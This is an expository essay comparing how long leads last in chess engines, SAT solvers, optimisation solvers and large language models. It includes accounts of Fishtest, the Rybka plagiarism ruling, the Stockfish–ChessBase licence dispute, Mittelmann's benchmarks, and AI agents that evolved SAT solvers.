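| 18 (May–July 2020) | Leela | 53.5–46.5 | 24 |
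| 19 (August–October 2020) | Leela | 54.5–45.5 | 31 |
| 20 (2020–21) | Leela | 53–47 | 21 |
| 21 (2021) | Leela | 56–44 | 42 |
| 22 (2022) | Komodo Dragon | 59.5–40.5 | 67 |
| 23 (2022) | Leela | 58.5–41.5 | 60 |
| 24 (2023) | Leela | 52–48 | 14 |
| 25 (2023) | Leela | 52–48 | 14 |
| 26 (2024) | Leela | 57–43 | 49 |
| 27 (2024–25) | Leela | 58.5–41.5 | 60 |
| 28 (2025) | Leela | 57.5–42.5 | 53 |
| 29 (January–April 2026) | Reckless | 59–41 | 63 |

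A single 100-game match has a wide margin of error, but luck does not explain Stockfish's twelve wins in a row. Winning margins are harder to compare across seasons because the organisers choose openings that favour one side to avoid too many draws. Season 20 had 22 decisive games and Season 29 had 64. Stockfish has lost some lesser events, including the eleventh TCEC Cup, which Leela won in 2023. In November 2026 it still had the highest rating on the CCRL list among engines that run on ordinary processors.

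The lead has lasted because Stockfish keeps improving. Stockfish 17, released in September 2024, was up to 46 Elo stronger than version 16. Stockfish 18 added up to 46 Elo, and Stockfish 19, released on 5 September 2026, added up to 44 more, for a gain of up to 90 Elo in two years. The best rivals must have improved at a similar rate, or the superfinals would have become far more one-sided. Stockfish beat Reckless by 63 Elo. At Stockfish's rate of improvement, that puts Reckless about where Stockfish was 17 months earlier. This is a rough figure because the developers measured their gains against older versions of Stockfish under different conditions.

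The public testing system, Fishtest, probably explains much of this steady progress. Since 2013, volunteers have lent it their computers to play a proposed version of Stockfish against the current one. As the games come in, the system compares two hypotheses, for instance that the change adds no playing strength and that it adds a specified small amount. It usually stops when the results are about 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. The developers then accept or reject the change.

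This lets them find very small improvements. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) records a test of an August 2026 change in which the new version won 36,650 games, lost 36,248 and drew 66,344, a gain of about 1 Elo. The change then had to pass another test of 71,720 games at a longer time limit. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so a programmer who could run only 600 games would have a margin of about 21 Elo and could not tell such a change from a harmful one. By November 2026 Fishtest had played more than 10.3 billion games, using over 20,900 years of processor time.

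Anyone can download Stockfish and read its code and test results. A rival building a different engine can borrow the ideas, but needs its own computers to test which ones work there. Stockfish also has more people to propose changes, and *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20* says its team is perhaps the largest of any engine. Komodo's team was small. Chessprogramming wiki's *Dragon by Komodo Chess* says Dragon 3.3 was expected to be the final version after the retirement of Kaufman and Mark Lefler, who ran Komodo Chess. In 2025 the engine dropped out of the top division for the first time, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish wins TCEC Premier Division, the Superfinal starts on Sunday*.

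Fishtest cannot be the whole explanation, because Stockfish already had it when it failed to win five of the eleven TCEC seasons from 7 to 17. Leela won two of those five, and its neural network was a bigger advance than small refinements could quickly offset. Stockfish's unbroken run began just before it adopted NNUE and has continued while its closest competitors have had neural networks too. Testing capacity may matter most when nobody has a fundamentally better method. Stockfish has also been good at adopting other people's advances. It got NNUE from shogi and much of its training data from Leela.

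A small team can still come close to Stockfish. Arseniy Surkov and two co-authors entered their engine Reckless in TCEC in August 2024. It came 22nd in one TCEC event in 2025 and eighth in the next, then finished the Season 29 Premier Division with 34 points to Stockfish's 35 (Chessdom, *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*). It scored 41 points in the superfinal, just below the 41.5 to 48 that Leela scored in the previous six (Blass 2026, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*).

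## How do SAT solver competitions spread new techniques?

A SAT solver looks for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, or proves that there are none. Engineers use them to check chip designs and software, among other things. Since 2002 developers have compared their solvers in a regular competition, which now requires every entrant to publish its source code. Anyone can start from the previous year's winner, and most of the leading teams do. If open code lets rivals catch up quickly, leads in this competition should be short, although the open-source chess engine Stockfish has stayed ahead of its rivals for years.

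### Satisfiability and clause learning

In the satisfiability problem (SAT), each variable is either true or false. A formula consists of clauses, and each clause lists conditions, at least one of which must hold. Here is a formula with three variables and three clauses:

1. *a* is false, or *b* is true
2. *a* is false, or *c* is true
3. *b* is false, or *c* is false

Making all three variables false satisfies every clause. No solution has *a* true, because the first clause would then require *b* to be true and the second would require *c*, which would violate the third clause. A person can check all eight combinations by hand, but a formula with 300 variables has more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

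Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which goes back to a solver of the 1990s called Grasp:

1. The solver picks a variable and guesses its value, for instance that *a* is true.
2. It looks for clauses in which every condition but one has failed. The remaining condition must hold, so the solver sets that variable too. In the example, it makes *b* and *c* true.
3. If every condition in some clause has failed, the solver traces which values caused the conflict. It then adds a new clause that forbids this combination. Here the new clause is simply "*a* is false".
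4. It undoes its guesses back to a point where the new clause forces a value, and carries on from there.
5. It stops when every variable has a value and no clause has failed, or when it finds a conflict that depends on no guess at all. In the second case the formula has no solution.

The new clause omits any guess that did not contribute to the conflict. If the solver had set 50 unrelated variables before *a*, it would still learn only that *a* is false, and it would not repeat the mistake under any other setting of those 50.

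### How quickly did techniques spread?

Solvers spend most of their time on step 2. Chaff, published in 2001, made this step much faster with a method called watched literals. A clause with ten conditions cannot force a value until nine of them have failed, so checking it after every change is wasteful. Chaff watches just two conditions in each clause and ignores the clause until one of them fails. It then looks for another condition that hasn't failed, and if there is none, the second watched condition must hold. Chaff also needed less computation to choose its guesses. It gave each variable a score that rose when the variable appeared in a newly learned clause and faded over time, and it guessed variables with high scores first. Grasp had instead tried to satisfy as many clauses as possible with each guess, which took a lot of computation.

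Rivals needed about a year to use Chaff's ideas. Armin Biere's Limmat won the 2002 competition in a tie-break by a single instance (one formula to solve). *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) reports that Limmat followed Chaff's ideas when the source code of zChaff, the Chaff team's own implementation, was not available. MiniSat refined the scoring further in 2003.

A solver learns so many clauses that it slows down unless it deletes most of them. In 2009 Gilles Audemard and Laurent Simon proposed a way to predict which clauses would be useful, and they used it in their solver, Glucose. Their measure groups the variables in a clause by the guess after which the solver set them, then counts the groups. A clause with six variables, four set after the third guess and two after the tenth, scores 2. Glucose keeps clauses with low scores because they connect few groups of variables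 and so are likely to force a value again soon. Glucose won in 2011 and 2012. The 2015 winner, abcdSAT, used Glucose as its main solver, and the MapleSAT series, which won from 2016, started from Glucose's code.

A later technique, vivification, shortens clauses. To test the clause "*a* or *b* or *c*", the solver temporarily makes *a* and *b* false. If step 2 then produces a conflict, *a* or *b* must be true, so the solver can drop *c*. Developers had used vivification only on the original formula until 2017, when that year's version of MapleSAT also applied it to learned clauses. By July 2018, Biere's solver CaDiCaL had its own implementation. *Clause Vivification by Unit Propagation in CDCL SAT Solvers* (2018) acknowledges that Biere explained this implementation to the MapleSAT developers.

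Published techniques are not always adopted so quickly. In 2012 Norbert Manthey, Marijn Heule and Biere described bounded variable addition, which introduces a new variable to replace many clauses with fewer. In the best case, 100 clauses that pair each of ten conditions with each of ten others become 20. The technique had little influence on the winning solvers for eleven years. Then Andrew Haberlandt and Harrison Green improved the rule for choosing between equally good replacements and added the result to CaDiCaL. Their solver won in 2023, solving 284 instances to the runner-up's 272 (Balyo, Heule and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2023*, 2023). By 2024, Biere's newer solver, Kissat, and several rivals had the technique. The original paper had been available since 2012, so developers probably adopted the technique after 2023 because it worked more reliably and they had seen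 it win.

### The competition's rules

The early competitions did not require entrants to publish their code, or even a program that others could run. By contrast, the SAT Competition rules for 2026 require a good deal:

- Every team publishes its source code, at least for research use, with a one- or two-page description of any unusual techniques.
- Each team in the main track supplies 20 new instances. At least ten must be too hard for MiniSat to solve in a minute but easy enough for the team's own solver to solve within an hour.
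- A solver that finds a formula satisfiable has to print the values. In the main track, a solver that finds it unsatisfiable has to produce a proof, which a separate program checks. The organisers disqualify solvers that give wrong answers.
- Teams can reuse one another's code without permission if the licence allows it, but they cannot enter a pure portfolio, which merely bundles solvers by different groups. (The track for large distributed systems is exempt.)
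- A separate "hack track" is for small changes to CaDiCaL.

The organisers rank solvers by PAR-2, a score that adds up running times and counts each unsolved instance as twice the time limit. The main track's limit is 5,000 seconds, so each unsolved instance adds 10,000 seconds to a solver's score.

These rules make it easy to test whether a rival's idea works. A developer can read the description, compile the code and run it on the same instances, and the proofs guard against solvers that are fast only because they give wrong answers. The ban on portfolios stops a team from winning just by running last year's best programs side by side. Commercial developers of optimisation software keep their code secret, so they offer their rivals nothing comparable.

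### From MiniSat to MapleSAT

Niklas Eén and Niklas Sörensson wrote MiniSat to be compact and readable, and dropped features that they considered redundant. Glucose grew out of MiniSat, and MapleSAT out of Glucose. Four versions of MapleSAT won between 2016 and 2019, each by a different set of authors:

- The 2016 version introduced a new rule for choosing guesses and alternated between two modes, one better at finding solutions and the other at proving that there are none. Chanseok Oh had proposed the alternation.
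- The 2017 version added vivification of learned clauses.
- The 2018 version sometimes undid only its latest guesses after a conflict instead of jumping far back.
- The 2019 version filtered out duplicate learned clauses.

So the lead in this line passed from team to team, and each team kept most of what its predecessors had built. To measure the progress, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*, ran old and new solvers on the same computers. These are some of their results:

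| Solver | 2011 instances solved (of 300) | 2022 instances solved (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Chaff (2001) | 103 | 47 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 193 | 190 |
| Glucose (2012) | 213 | 201 |
| MapleSAT (2016) | 217 | 237 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 235 | 245 |
| Kissat (2020) | 242 | 276 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022) | 249 | 281 |

In *The SAT Museum*, Biere and colleagues find that solvers improve slowly from year to year, with a jump every three to five years. Developers tune their solvers on recent instances, which favours the newer programs in the right-hand column, but the solvers rank in the same order on the 2011 instances.

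Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, who helped create Grasp, have both argued that the field has had no major breakthrough in nearly two decades. Biere and colleagues wrote their paper partly to refute this, and they acknowledge that they all have a stake in the competition as entrants or organisers. They also cite a study by Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, which tested solvers on series of related questions instead of single formulas. In that study, recent competition winners outperformed MiniSat on only two families of problems.

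In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) examined how much of the progress in SAT solving comes from algorithms and how much from faster computers. They ran modern solvers on a computer from 1999, with a 467 MHz processor, and old solvers on a computer from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 instances.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
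|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| Siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |

Modern software on the old computer solved 94 instances on average, while old software on the new computer solved 80. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have contributed at least as much as hardware. The two also reinforced each other. Old software on the old computer solved 53 instances on average. New hardware alone added 27 to that and new software alone added 41, but both together added 138. The exact split depends on the choice of instances, and the team had to leave out many modern ones because they were too large for the old computer.

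### Does Kissat's lead survive publication?

Kissat won the main track in 2020. Other teams modified it and won in 2021 and 2022, so its first lead lasted about a year. In 2024 a new version of Kissat finished first in all three main-track categories, which cover satisfiable instances, unsatisfiable instances and both combined. It solved 306 instances overall, against 290 and 285 for the next two (Heule, Iser and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2024*, 2024). Its PAR-2 score (lower is better) was 19 per cent below the runner-up's. The runners-up descended from earlier versions of Kissat, but Kissat's developers describe them as "far behind" in the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*.

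Rivals had only the older version's code, so this is not clear evidence that a lead can survive the publication of code. One of the new version's techniques was clausal congruence closure, which finds variables that must always have equal values and merges them. Its inventors presented their paper on it at the conference where the organisers announced the results, so rivals had little chance to use it that year.

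In 2025, Kissat's developers entered essentially the same program as in 2024, and a derivative called AE-Kissat-MAB beat it by 327 solved instances to 321, according to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025). The derivative solved ten more satisfiable instances and four fewer unsatisfiable ones. Two of its developers, Mao Luo and Chu-Min Li, had worked on vivification of learned clauses in 2017, so they were not new to the field. The 2024 version of Kissat had led for at most a year, but an annual competition cannot show exactly when a rival caught up.

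The 2026 winner combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that exploits symmetry. If swapping two variables leaves a formula unchanged, a solver can waste time on two versions of the same failure. Satsuma adds clauses that rule out one of them. Satsuma's latest version then simplifies the formula and looks for new symmetries, repeating this until it finds none or reaches a limit (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026*, 2026). The combination with Kissat solved 276 instances (SAtRes, *Our FLoC 2026*, 2026). Schreiber and colleagues put Satsuma and Kissat into their own parallel solver, Mallob, and won the parallel track that year.

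Kissat's code is public, and solvers built on it have overtaken it. Expertise seems to last longer than any particular lead. Biere wrote or co-wrote the winners of 2002, 2009, 2013, 2014, 2020 and 2024, and lost the lead each time within a few years. The University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* records that the organisers gave him an award in 2026 because many other winners were built on his published code. CaDiCaL's own developers won even the 2023 hack track, in which anyone can modify CaDiCaL.

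Part of this expertise is hard to get from reading code. The competition's organisers call refined implementation techniques, along with new algorithms, "vital" to the field's progress (SAT Competition, 2025). Moving a technique from one solver to another can also take a lot of work. Kissat's developers spent the year before the 2025 competition transferring its features to CaDiCaL, which they had also written. In *CaDiCaL, Gimsatul, IsaSAT and Kissat Entering the SAT Competition 2025*, Biere, Faller and colleagues (2025) report that CaDiCaL grew from about 46,000 lines of code to 64,000, partly because they wanted its proofs to be faster to check. In preliminary tests it was still slower than Kissat unless they counted proof-checking time, but in the competition it came first on unsatisfiable instances.

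However, expertise does not guarantee that a former winner will win again. Glucose's developers entered a new version in 2022 and won no medals. In LaBRI's *Most recent news* (2022), one of them called that version a first step towards rebooting the solver.

### AI agents that recombine solvers

In 2025 a team mostly from NVIDIA tested how far AI agents could get by modifying published solvers. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, gave their system, SATLUTION, five solvers from the 2024 competition, including Kissat. It then went through 70 cycles:

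1. One language model studied the earlier results and planned a change.
2. Another edited the solver's code.
3. The system compiled the new version and ran it on 115 simple formulas to catch crashes and obvious errors.
4. It checked the solver's answers and proofs on harder instances with known results.
5. If the version passed, the system ran it on all 400 instances from 2024 and used the results to plan the next change.

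The last step, benchmarking, took only about an hour per cycle because the team had 800 processor nodes. At that rate, all 70 cycles would have needed about three days of benchmarking, plus the time the agents spent writing and repairing code.

The team then tested the evolved solvers on the 2025 instances, which had not been used in developing them. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 400. On the same machines, the competition winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334 and Kissat solved 331, both slightly more than in the official results because the hardware was different. The best evolved solver led the winner by 13 instances, more than four times the winner's lead over Kissat.

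Yu and colleagues present this as a victory over human-designed solvers, but AE-Kissat-MAB's developers had used language models to optimise it, as Ding, Luo and colleagues describe in *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution*. SATLUTION also relied on people, who chose the five solvers, built the testing system and wrote the initial rules for the agents. In an earlier trial of 20 cycles without those rules, seven cycles failed and eight produced much worse solvers.

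Much of SATLUTION's work was recombining existing techniques. It improved fastest in the first five to ten cycles, partly by combining the strengths of the five solvers. Later versions included symmetry breaking from an existing tool and finer control over vivification. The agents added more than 10,000 lines of code, and the changes were so entangled that the team could not say how much each one helped. Still, Yu and colleagues say they have limited knowledge of solver internals, and they surpassed the specialists within weeks of the 2025 results. In this field, at least, a lead based on a better combination of published ideas may now last only as long as it takes to run the tests. That speed depends on the competition's public code, which gave the agents a starting point, and on its common instances and automatic proof checks, which gave them a reliable way to tell whether a change had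 worked.

Without the code, the agents' task is harder. *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026) describes an attempt to build a solver for MaxSAT, a related problem where the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. A researcher gave OpenAI's models about 30 papers but no code from other solvers. Within four weeks, on a $20 subscription, the models wrote more than 25,000 lines of code, and tests of the finished versions found no wrong answers. A leading solver solved 25 instances that all three versions of the new program missed, and missed 9 that at least one version solved. The models were good at turning the papers' main ideas into code, but weaker at the low-level engineering that makes a solver fast.

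## Do leads last longer when the source code is closed?

SAT developers have to publish their code to compete, but companies that sell software usually keep theirs secret. Rivals have to work from manuals, some published papers and the program's behaviour. In chess, closed engines led from 2005 until about 2013, when the open-source engine Stockfish began to overtake them. In mathematical optimisation, commercial solvers are still several times as fast as the best open ones.

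### Rybka's five years

Vasik Rajlich released the first public version of his chess engine Rybka on 5 December 2005, without its source code. Rybka had finished 53rd out of 54 in an online tournament less than two years earlier, but the public version went straight to the top of the rating lists. Even the International Computer Games Association (ICGA, 2012), which banned Rajlich, accepted that Rybka had led the lists for five years without a break.

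Rybka 3 came out in August 2008. That month, *CCRL 40/40, 40/4 and FRC lists updated (15-08-2008)* (2008) put it 200 Elo ahead of the next three engines at Fischer Random chess, a variant with shuffled starting positions. Its lead in ordinary chess was also large, though the size may have differed. Rybka 3 was still first on the *CEGT* (2009) list of November 2009, with 77.5 per cent of the points from 2,513 games against opponents rated 215 Elo lower on average.

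Rajlich kept releasing stronger versions of Rybka, so no single version went unmatched for five years. In early 2011 the closed-source engine Houdini beat Rybka 4 by 23.5 to 16.5, a difference of about 61 Elo with a margin of error about as large. If Houdini really was stronger, it had matched Rybka 3 within 29 months of that version's release, and Rybka 4 within eight.

### What Rybka took from Fruit

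Rybka appeared about six months after Fabien Letouzey published the code of his chess engine Fruit 2.1. The forum thread *FIDE Rules on ICGA* quotes Rybka's author, Vasik Rajlich, as saying at the time that he had gone through the code "forwards and backwards and took many things". In the same remarks, he said that Hiarcs, Fritz, Zappa and other engines had made a massive jump after Fruit's publication.

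In June 2011 the ICGA's executive ruled by five votes to none that Rajlich had plagiarised Fruit and another engine, Crafty. Doggers reported in *Rybka disqualified and banned from World Computer Chess Championships* that it took away Rybka's four world championship titles and banned Rajlich for life. The ICGA's rules required entrants to say who wrote any code theirs was derived from. The main evidence was a comparison by the programmer Zach Wegner, who had studied Rybka's machine code and found that Rybka and Fruit measured pawn weaknesses, piece mobility and king safety in almost the same way.

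Riis (2012), in *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part four)*, objected that Rajlich had taken ideas, not code. Rajlich had not kept the source code of the early Rybka, and nobody else had it, so the investigators wrote the "Rybka" code in their side-by-side comparison themselves. One of them, Robert Hyatt, later said they had made it match Fruit as closely as possible. Riis also complained that Rajlich's competitors sat on the panel. The ICGA replied that no panel member had voted to acquit and that Rajlich had declined every invitation to defend himself. In 2015 the ethics commission of FIDE, the world chess federation, gave the ICGA a warning over its handling of the case.

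Both sides agree that Rajlich studied Fruit closely and used its ideas. He guessed that Rybka would have been only 20 Elo weaker without Fruit, which the ICGA found hard to believe. His rivals could also read Fruit's source code but still trailed for years, so Rybka's lead must have come largely from what Rajlich added, which they could not read.

### From Rybka to Ippolit and Houdini

Rajlich's customers did have the compiled program, whose machine instructions a programmer can translate back into readable code. The translation loses the original names and layout, which is why the ICGA could not recover Rajlich's source, but it keeps the logic and the numbers.

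In May 2009, nine months after Rybka 3, anonymous programmers released an engine called Ippolit with its source code. Rajlich said it was a decompiled Rybka. He had made a similar complaint about Strelka, a 2007 engine, although Letouzey considered it a derivative of Fruit. Some chess forums refused to carry material of doubtful legality, so few people knew about Ippolit, and could study its code, until October 2009.

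Robert Houdart's Houdini, first released in May 2010, built on the Ippolit engines. By mid-2011, The Week in Chess' *Rybka banned by International Games Federation* reported that Houdini and others had recently overtaken Rybka. If Rajlich was right about Ippolit, the knowledge had passed from an open engine to Rybka, which was closed, then to Ippolit, which was open, and then to Houdini, which was also closed. Keeping Rybka's code secret had delayed his rivals by months.

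### Stockfish and ChessBase

Houdini led for roughly three years. Komodo, also closed-source, won a TCEC season in late 2013, and Stockfish won its first in 2014. Houdini won again in December 2017, but that victory turned out to owe a lot to Stockfish.

Stockfish's licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), lets anyone change the program and sell the result if buyers get the source code and the same rights. In 2021 the German company ChessBase was selling two products, Houdini 6 and Fat Fritz 2, that did not meet these terms. Stockfish's *Our lawsuit against ChessBase* accused the company of hiding the origin of key parts of both products.

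Fat Fritz 2 was Stockfish with a larger neural network, which Albert Silver had spent nearly a year training. In Lichess' *Full Matthias Wüllenweber Interview*, ChessBase's co-founder admitted breaking the licence and playing down Stockfish's role. He defended the network as original and said ChessBase would publish it only if it beat Stockfish 12. He thought Houdart, the developer of Houdini, had put Stockfish's ideas in his own words. But in the settlement of November 2022, ChessBase accepted that both Fat Fritz 2 and Houdini were based on Stockfish. It agreed to stop selling them and to appoint an officer to check its compliance with free-software licences. The Stockfish developers asked for no money and agreed to restore ChessBase's licence after a year.

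So Houdini's developer started from the leading open engine, added private changes and briefly moved ahead. Silver's changes seem to have gained less. Lichess' *Stockfish vs ChessBase, Round 1* quotes Joost VandeVondele, a Stockfish maintainer and so not a neutral judge, as saying that Fat Fritz 2 did not impress on independent rating lists. Lichess also reports that ChessBase had compared Fat Fritz 2 with an old version of Stockfish.

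### Torch

Chess.com, the largest chess website, hired developers of several strong engines to write a new one, Torch, and kept the code private. *Announcing Torch*, from June 2023, describes it as the second-best engine, with the goal of becoming the best. A year later its lead developer, Andrew Grant, announced that work to make it stronger had ended. In *End of the Torch Experiement*, he wrote that Torch had repeatedly beaten Leela in fast games but had never won a rapid event. He saw little value in going further unless Torch could clearly pass Stockfish.

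Grant also said he would be annoyed if someone reverse-engineered Torch to find the 10 or 20 Elo that its ideas might add to Stockfish. That is a small amount for a team of specialists to have kept secret, and each of Stockfish's last few releases gained more. In *The Real #2 Chess Engine* (2026), he confirmed that he had no plans to resume. Chessdom reports that when Torch entered TCEC in 2026, it came fifth of eight in the top division, with 27 points from 56 games. The four engines above it were all open-source, and Stockfish finished eight points ahead.

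In chess, closed code has not produced longer leads. The open-source engine Stockfish has been at the top for more than six years, longer than the closed-source Rybka was.

### Mixed-integer programming

Airlines, manufacturers and power companies use optimisation software to find the cheapest plan that meets a list of constraints. In mixed-integer programming, some decisions must be whole numbers, such as how many warehouses a retailer opens.

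A solver first ignores that requirement, which makes the problem much easier. Suppose the cheapest plan then costs £9 million and has one warehouse 0.4 open. The solver splits the problem into two, one with the warehouse closed and one with it fully open, and solves both in the same way. If plans with the warehouse open cost at least £11 million, and the solver has already found a workable plan for £10 million, it can discard them all.

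With 50 possible warehouses there are more than a quadrillion combinations, so a solver must discard most of them early to be fast. Solvers first simplify the problem, add constraints that rule out fractional answers, look for good plans early and choose carefully where to split the problem. Developers can improve each of these steps in many small ways.

### How large is the commercial lead?

Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University has compared solvers since the 1990s. He averages their times with a shifted geometric mean. For *N* problems with times *t₁* to *t_N* in seconds,

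average = ((t₁ + 10) × (t₂ + 10) × … × (t_N + 10))^(1/N) − 10

The average here is a shifted geometric mean, which adds 10 seconds to each time, takes the geometric mean, and then subtracts 10 seconds. If a solver takes 1 second on one problem and 1,000 on another, this average is 95 seconds. An ordinary mean would be about 500, almost all of it from the harder problem. Adding the 10 seconds keeps differences on very easy problems from counting for too much.

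The table uses results from *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019), a talk that Mittelmann updated in March 2026. Every solver had two hours per problem on the same 240 problems. The times are rescaled here so that COPT, a commercial solver from the Chinese company Cardinal Operations, is 1 in both periods.

| Solver | Code | Time, 2023 | Solved, 2023 | Time, 2025–26 | Solved, 2025–26 |
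|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | Closed | 0.65 | 227 | – | – |
| COPT | Closed | 1 | 212 | 1 | 219 |
| HiGHS | Open | 5.7 | 159 | 7.4 | 162 |
| SCIP | Open | 7.1 | 137 | 9.9 | 136 |

In 2023, HiGHS took about nine times as long as Gurobi, and SCIP eleven times. The open solvers fell further behind COPT over the next two years, although the computer and the arrangement of the problems also changed. *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks* gives similar ratios for a separate set of problems that have no solution. In December 2025, HiGHS took 8.3 times as long as COPT to detect that these problems had no solution, and SCIP took 9.2 times as long.

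The gap is smaller for users who need a good plan quickly, without proof that it is the best. GAMS's *Expanding the Focus* (2026) introduced a benchmark that scores how close each solver's best plan so far is to the best known plan throughout the run. In Mittelmann's summary, HiGHS's score was 4.3 times as bad as that of a composite of commercial solvers, and SCIP's was 5.7 times as bad. HiGHS proved its plan optimal for 97 of the 233 problems, compared with 180 for the composite.

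Outsiders can no longer measure the leads among the commercial solvers in this way, because the companies have had their results removed from Mittelmann's benchmarks. At a conference in 2018, Gurobi advertised that it was 2.69 times as fast as IBM's CPLEX and 5.51 times as fast as FICO's Xpress on 99 problems selected from Mittelmann's 240. Gurobi apologised at the conference, but IBM and FICO demanded that Mittelmann remove their results, and he removed Gurobi's too. Gurobi's results later returned, but the company withdrew them in August 2024, according to Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*. Alibaba's MindOpt followed that December.

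### Why the gap has lasted

Secrecy alone is a poor explanation for the open solvers' lag, because it affects commercial rivals too. Neither COPT's developers nor HiGHS's could read Gurobi's code, yet in 2023 COPT took only 1.5 times as long as Gurobi. Commercial developers can also read the open solvers' code, but the open solvers' developers have no comparable access to commercial code.

Money probably explains more of the commercial solvers' lead than closed source code does. A company can pay engineers to spend years on unglamorous special cases, and it can hire people from open projects. Tobias Achterberg, who wrote SCIP, later worked on the commercial solvers CPLEX and then Gurobi.

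Customers also send companies the problems that the companies' solvers handle badly. These show engineers what to improve and let them test whether a small change helps. Public collections are less useful for this because solvers' times vary widely for accidental reasons. When Mittelmann reshuffled the rows and columns of his 240 problems, which does not change their solutions, the average time of Huawei's OptVerse rose from 117 to 173 seconds. COPT's fell from 133 to 101, though a newer version may account for part of that. An improvement of a few per cent would be hard to detect among such swings. Stockfish's developers solved the same problem by playing huge numbers of games on volunteers' computers, but open solvers have no equivalent supply of private industrial problems.

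Small improvements compound. Thirty changes that each make a solver 8 per cent faster together make it about ten times as fast, since 1.08³⁰ is about 10. A rival that discovered five of the thirty would still take nearly seven times as long to solve the same problem. It would also have trouble discovering them, because the only effect visible from outside is that the other solver finishes sooner.

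### PDLP, an idea that spread quickly

A single published idea can spread much faster. Linear programming is the easier version of the problem, without the whole-number requirement. Traditional methods for it repeatedly solve large systems of equations, which graphics processors do not handle well. In 2021 a team mostly from Google published PDLP, a method that avoids solving such systems, along with its code.

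PDLP keeps a trial plan *x* and a price *y* for each constraint. If *c* lists the costs and the constraints require *Ax* to be at least *b*, its core is two steps, repeated many times:

new x = x − τ(c − Aᵀy)

new y = y + σ(b − A(2 · new x − x))

After each step, the algorithm replaces negative numbers with zero. The first step makes the plan cheaper at current prices, and the second raises the price of any constraint that the plan violates. The constants τ and σ set the step sizes. Both steps use only multiplication and addition, which graphics processors do very quickly. PDLP needs further refinements to work well, but the PDLP paper describes those too.

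By early 2024, both the open solver HiGHS and the commercial solver COPT included versions of PDLP. On Mittelmann's 65 linear problems, the original PDLP, running on an ordinary processor, took 17 times as long as COPT in 2023. By late 2025, NVIDIA's open cuOpt, running on a graphics processor, had nearly caught up, taking 1.06 times as long as COPT's own graphics-processor version. Another open graphics-processor program, cuPDLPx, took 1.94 times as long, and HiGHS, on an ordinary processor, took 26 times as long. On a newer chip in 2026, cuOpt took 1.19 times as long as COPT and cuPDLPx took 1.74 times as long.

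PDLP produces approximate answers and has not closed the gap in mixed-integer programming, where commercial solvers lead because they combine many techniques. Anyone who reads the paper can program PDLP's two steps, but there is no comparable description of everything that makes Gurobi fast. Even with a complete list, a rival would still have to program, combine and test hundreds of items. Much of this difficulty would remain if the code were public. Stockfish's rivals can read all of its small improvements and still have not passed it.

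People who improve closed-source software can take much of what they know with them when they leave. Zonghao Gu, Edward Rothberg and Robert Bixby had all worked on CPLEX before they founded Gurobi. Bixby presented the new solver's first results in late 2008, 18 months after they began. Gu and Rothberg had spent only nine of those months writing the code. Mittelmann added Gurobi to his benchmarks in 2010, and it overtook CPLEX within the next few years, apparently before 2013.

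## How quickly did rivals match GPT-3, GPT-4 and the first reasoning models?

AI developers have held their leads for much less time than the makers of commercial optimisation solvers, whose products are still several times faster than the best open ones. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and a rival first matched it about seven months later. The first match took about a year for GPT-4, published in March 2023, and about four months for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, published in September 2024.

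### GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. A user could put a few examples of a task into the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and GPT-3 would often continue the pattern correctly without further training. OpenAI's paper gave the architecture, training process and settings, but the company kept the model, data and training code to itself and sold access through an online service.

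Cottier's case studies for Rethink Priorities cover GPT-3 and eight similar models. DeepMind had Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, by December 2020 but did not publish it for another year. Outsiders could therefore have believed that OpenAI was the only developer with such a model until May 2021, when others began to announce similar ones. Cottier estimates that Google took 18 months to surpass GPT-3, with its PaLM model.

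Cottier thinks the cost of compute held rivals back most, followed by a shortage of people who had trained large models. In his model of an average project, compute cost 16 times as much as salaries, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 81 times. Money and skill could partly replace each other. With about $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by 2022, because that budget would have left little room for failed runs. With $10 million, about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training billion-parameter models could have done it.

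The code and data that OpenAI withheld seem to have mattered less. Cottier estimates that the lack of public training code delayed the volunteers at EleutherAI by two months and Meta by two weeks. The lack of a large dataset, and of code to prepare one, delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks. But EleutherAI also saved about a month by copying GPT-3's published settings. These are rough guesses, but even together the delays make up only a small part of the 23 months between GPT-3 and Meta's replica, OPT-175B.

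Meta had not started its project for most of that time. Cottier estimates that Meta took 78 days to go from starting the project to having a trained model, including 33 days of training. Publication came another four months later, so Meta therefore began about 16 months into the period. Google and DeepMind could also have started sooner, but they were not convinced that much larger models would be worth building. Waiting made the job easier for Meta, which could use newer chips and NVIDIA's training code.

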